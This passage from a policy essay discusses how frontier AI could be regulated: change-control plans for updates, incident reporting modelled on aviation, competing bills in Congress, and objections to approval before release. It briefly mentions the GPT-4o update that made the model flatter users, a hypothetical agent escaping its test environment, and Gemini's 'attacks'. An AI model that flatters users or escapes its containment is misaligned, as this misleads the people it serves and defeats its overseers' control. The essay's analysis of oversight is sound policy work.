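Restrictions on use are hard to enforce as well. A program's owner and a thief can send identical requests to find flaws in it. Verifying users helps, but it excludes some legitimate ones, such as a small hospital whose only IT worker never applied. If a model's weights are published, the developer cannot enforce any limits on its use.

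### A change control plan for updates

The FDA lets makers of medical AI agree with it in advance on a plan for certain updates. A similar plan for a chatbot could cover changes that made it cheaper to run or better at Portuguese. As in the FDA's plans, the company would compare each new version with both the previous one and the original.

The plan would have to cover the model's instructions, memory and tools, since any of these can change its behavior. It would also have to require testing changes together, a lesson from the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users.

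It would be better to base the need for a new approval on the effect of changes than on their number. For example, any update that raised the score on a hacking test by more than five points could go back to the people who approved the original system. Otherwise a company could avoid a new approval by dividing one large change into ten small ones.

Automated tests keep the cost down, but urgent repairs should not have to wait for all of them. If thousands of people are using a new jailbreak, the company should install a fix at once, finish testing afterwards, and be ready to reverse the fix. The plan works least well for abilities that nobody thought to list. An update meant only to improve a general model's coding might also make it better at writing malware, a risk that doesn't arise with a program that grades retinal photographs.

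### Reporting incidents and near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

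NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally does not penalize someone for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days. Reporting to NASA is voluntary, but aircraft operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the NTSB.

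The AI industry could use both mandatory and confidential reports. Companies would have to disclose actual harm and the most serious near misses, such as an agent that escaped from its test environment before staff stopped it. Employees could report smaller problems in confidence to a body that neither regulates nor pays them. If Google had quickly noticed Gemini's attacks in May and shared what happened, AISI could have reconsidered its own internet access before its tests in July.

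Companies would need rules about what to report, or the important cases would get lost among the rest. LawAI cites an Axios report that AI companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something problematic. Some details would have to stay secret so that attackers couldn't copy them. The system would also miss anything companies didn't monitor, and Cruise's false report shows that a company may leave out the worst part of an incident even when the law requires it to report. Confidential reports from staff can help reveal such omissions, if staff believe they won't lose their jobs for speaking up.

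Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these practices to transfer. It doesn't require fixed operating conditions or a human baseline, and it can cover models the public has never used.

### The proposals in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI publicly supported licensing frontier models around the time of the first global AI safety summit, in 2023. The federal government later became more worried about holding back AI development and opposed state efforts to regulate it.

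Congress now has three main bills, and Amodei published an outline for legislation on November 30, 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the bills, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the outline:

| Proposal | Who would test models | What would control their release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
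| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Every advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block them |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or organizations they license | Testing would be mandatory, and the government could block a model |

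The three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to FAI. CBS News reported in September that OpenAI supported that act's requirement for independent audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

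Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues consider it a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, although no law requires a company to wait for approval. They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. The act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

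Amodei similarly wants the government to be able to block internal use as well as public releases, through a defined administrative process. Anthropic already follows a short version of his proposed waiting period. After training a model, it waits 14 days before letting that model do research to improve later models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

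Some advocates want the government to set the standards whatever else a bill contains. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked for enforceable federal safety standards and independent evaluations before internal or external use. Under such a law, an auditor could find a model too dangerous even if it complied with the company's own framework.

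### Objections to government approval

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, but people who favor regulation have also criticized the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make serious harm more likely, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

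Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but they would still favor companies that could afford a large compliance department when they reached the frontier. Private verifiers bring another risk of capture. If developers choose and pay them, the verifiers will be in much the same position as Boeing's authorized representatives.

Delay is a drawback of requiring approval before release. If a company released four models a year and each waited six weeks for approval, its customers would spend almost half the year without its best model. Testing an earlier version during training would shorten the wait, but somebody would still have to check that the results applied to the finished model. A legal deadline would make the wait predictable, but the studies of drug approvals suggest that it could also lead to hurried decisions, especially if a model could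 go on sale automatically once time ran out.

Opponents also fear that China would catch up while American companies waited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this argument and rejects a general pause because authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He would combine regulation with stricter export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centers, and better protection against theft and copying. His plan depends on these controls working. A review of a few weeks would threaten an American lead much less than an open-ended pause, particularly if development continued during the review. Limits on using new models for AI research would threaten that lead more than a short review, because they would slow development.

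The last major objection is that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that nobody can say when testing is sufficient. It concludes that the government should license private verifiers to develop the science. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar case in a statement published by Capitol Releases, arguing that detailed rules would stay fixed while the technology changed.

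Tests for AI are still immature, which is a good reason not to write particular tests or scores into a statute. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company, which has to rely on the same tests. The FAA can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so it also checks how engineers design and review the software. A regulator could do the same with AI, and could require developers to show that a model is safe enough rather than require others to show that it is dangerous. If the tests stayed very poor, that burden of proof could block useful models for a long time. Whether that would be worse than releasing a dangerous model depends on the harm at stake, so the burden could be heavier for a model with new hacking abilities than for one that writes better Portuguese.

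Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton reports that they are expected to take a more active approach. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, predicts that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. The SAFE AI Act does have a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who welcomes "an outside set of eyes" on companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If it became law in June 2027, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other rules would not take effect for 18 months, until December 2028.
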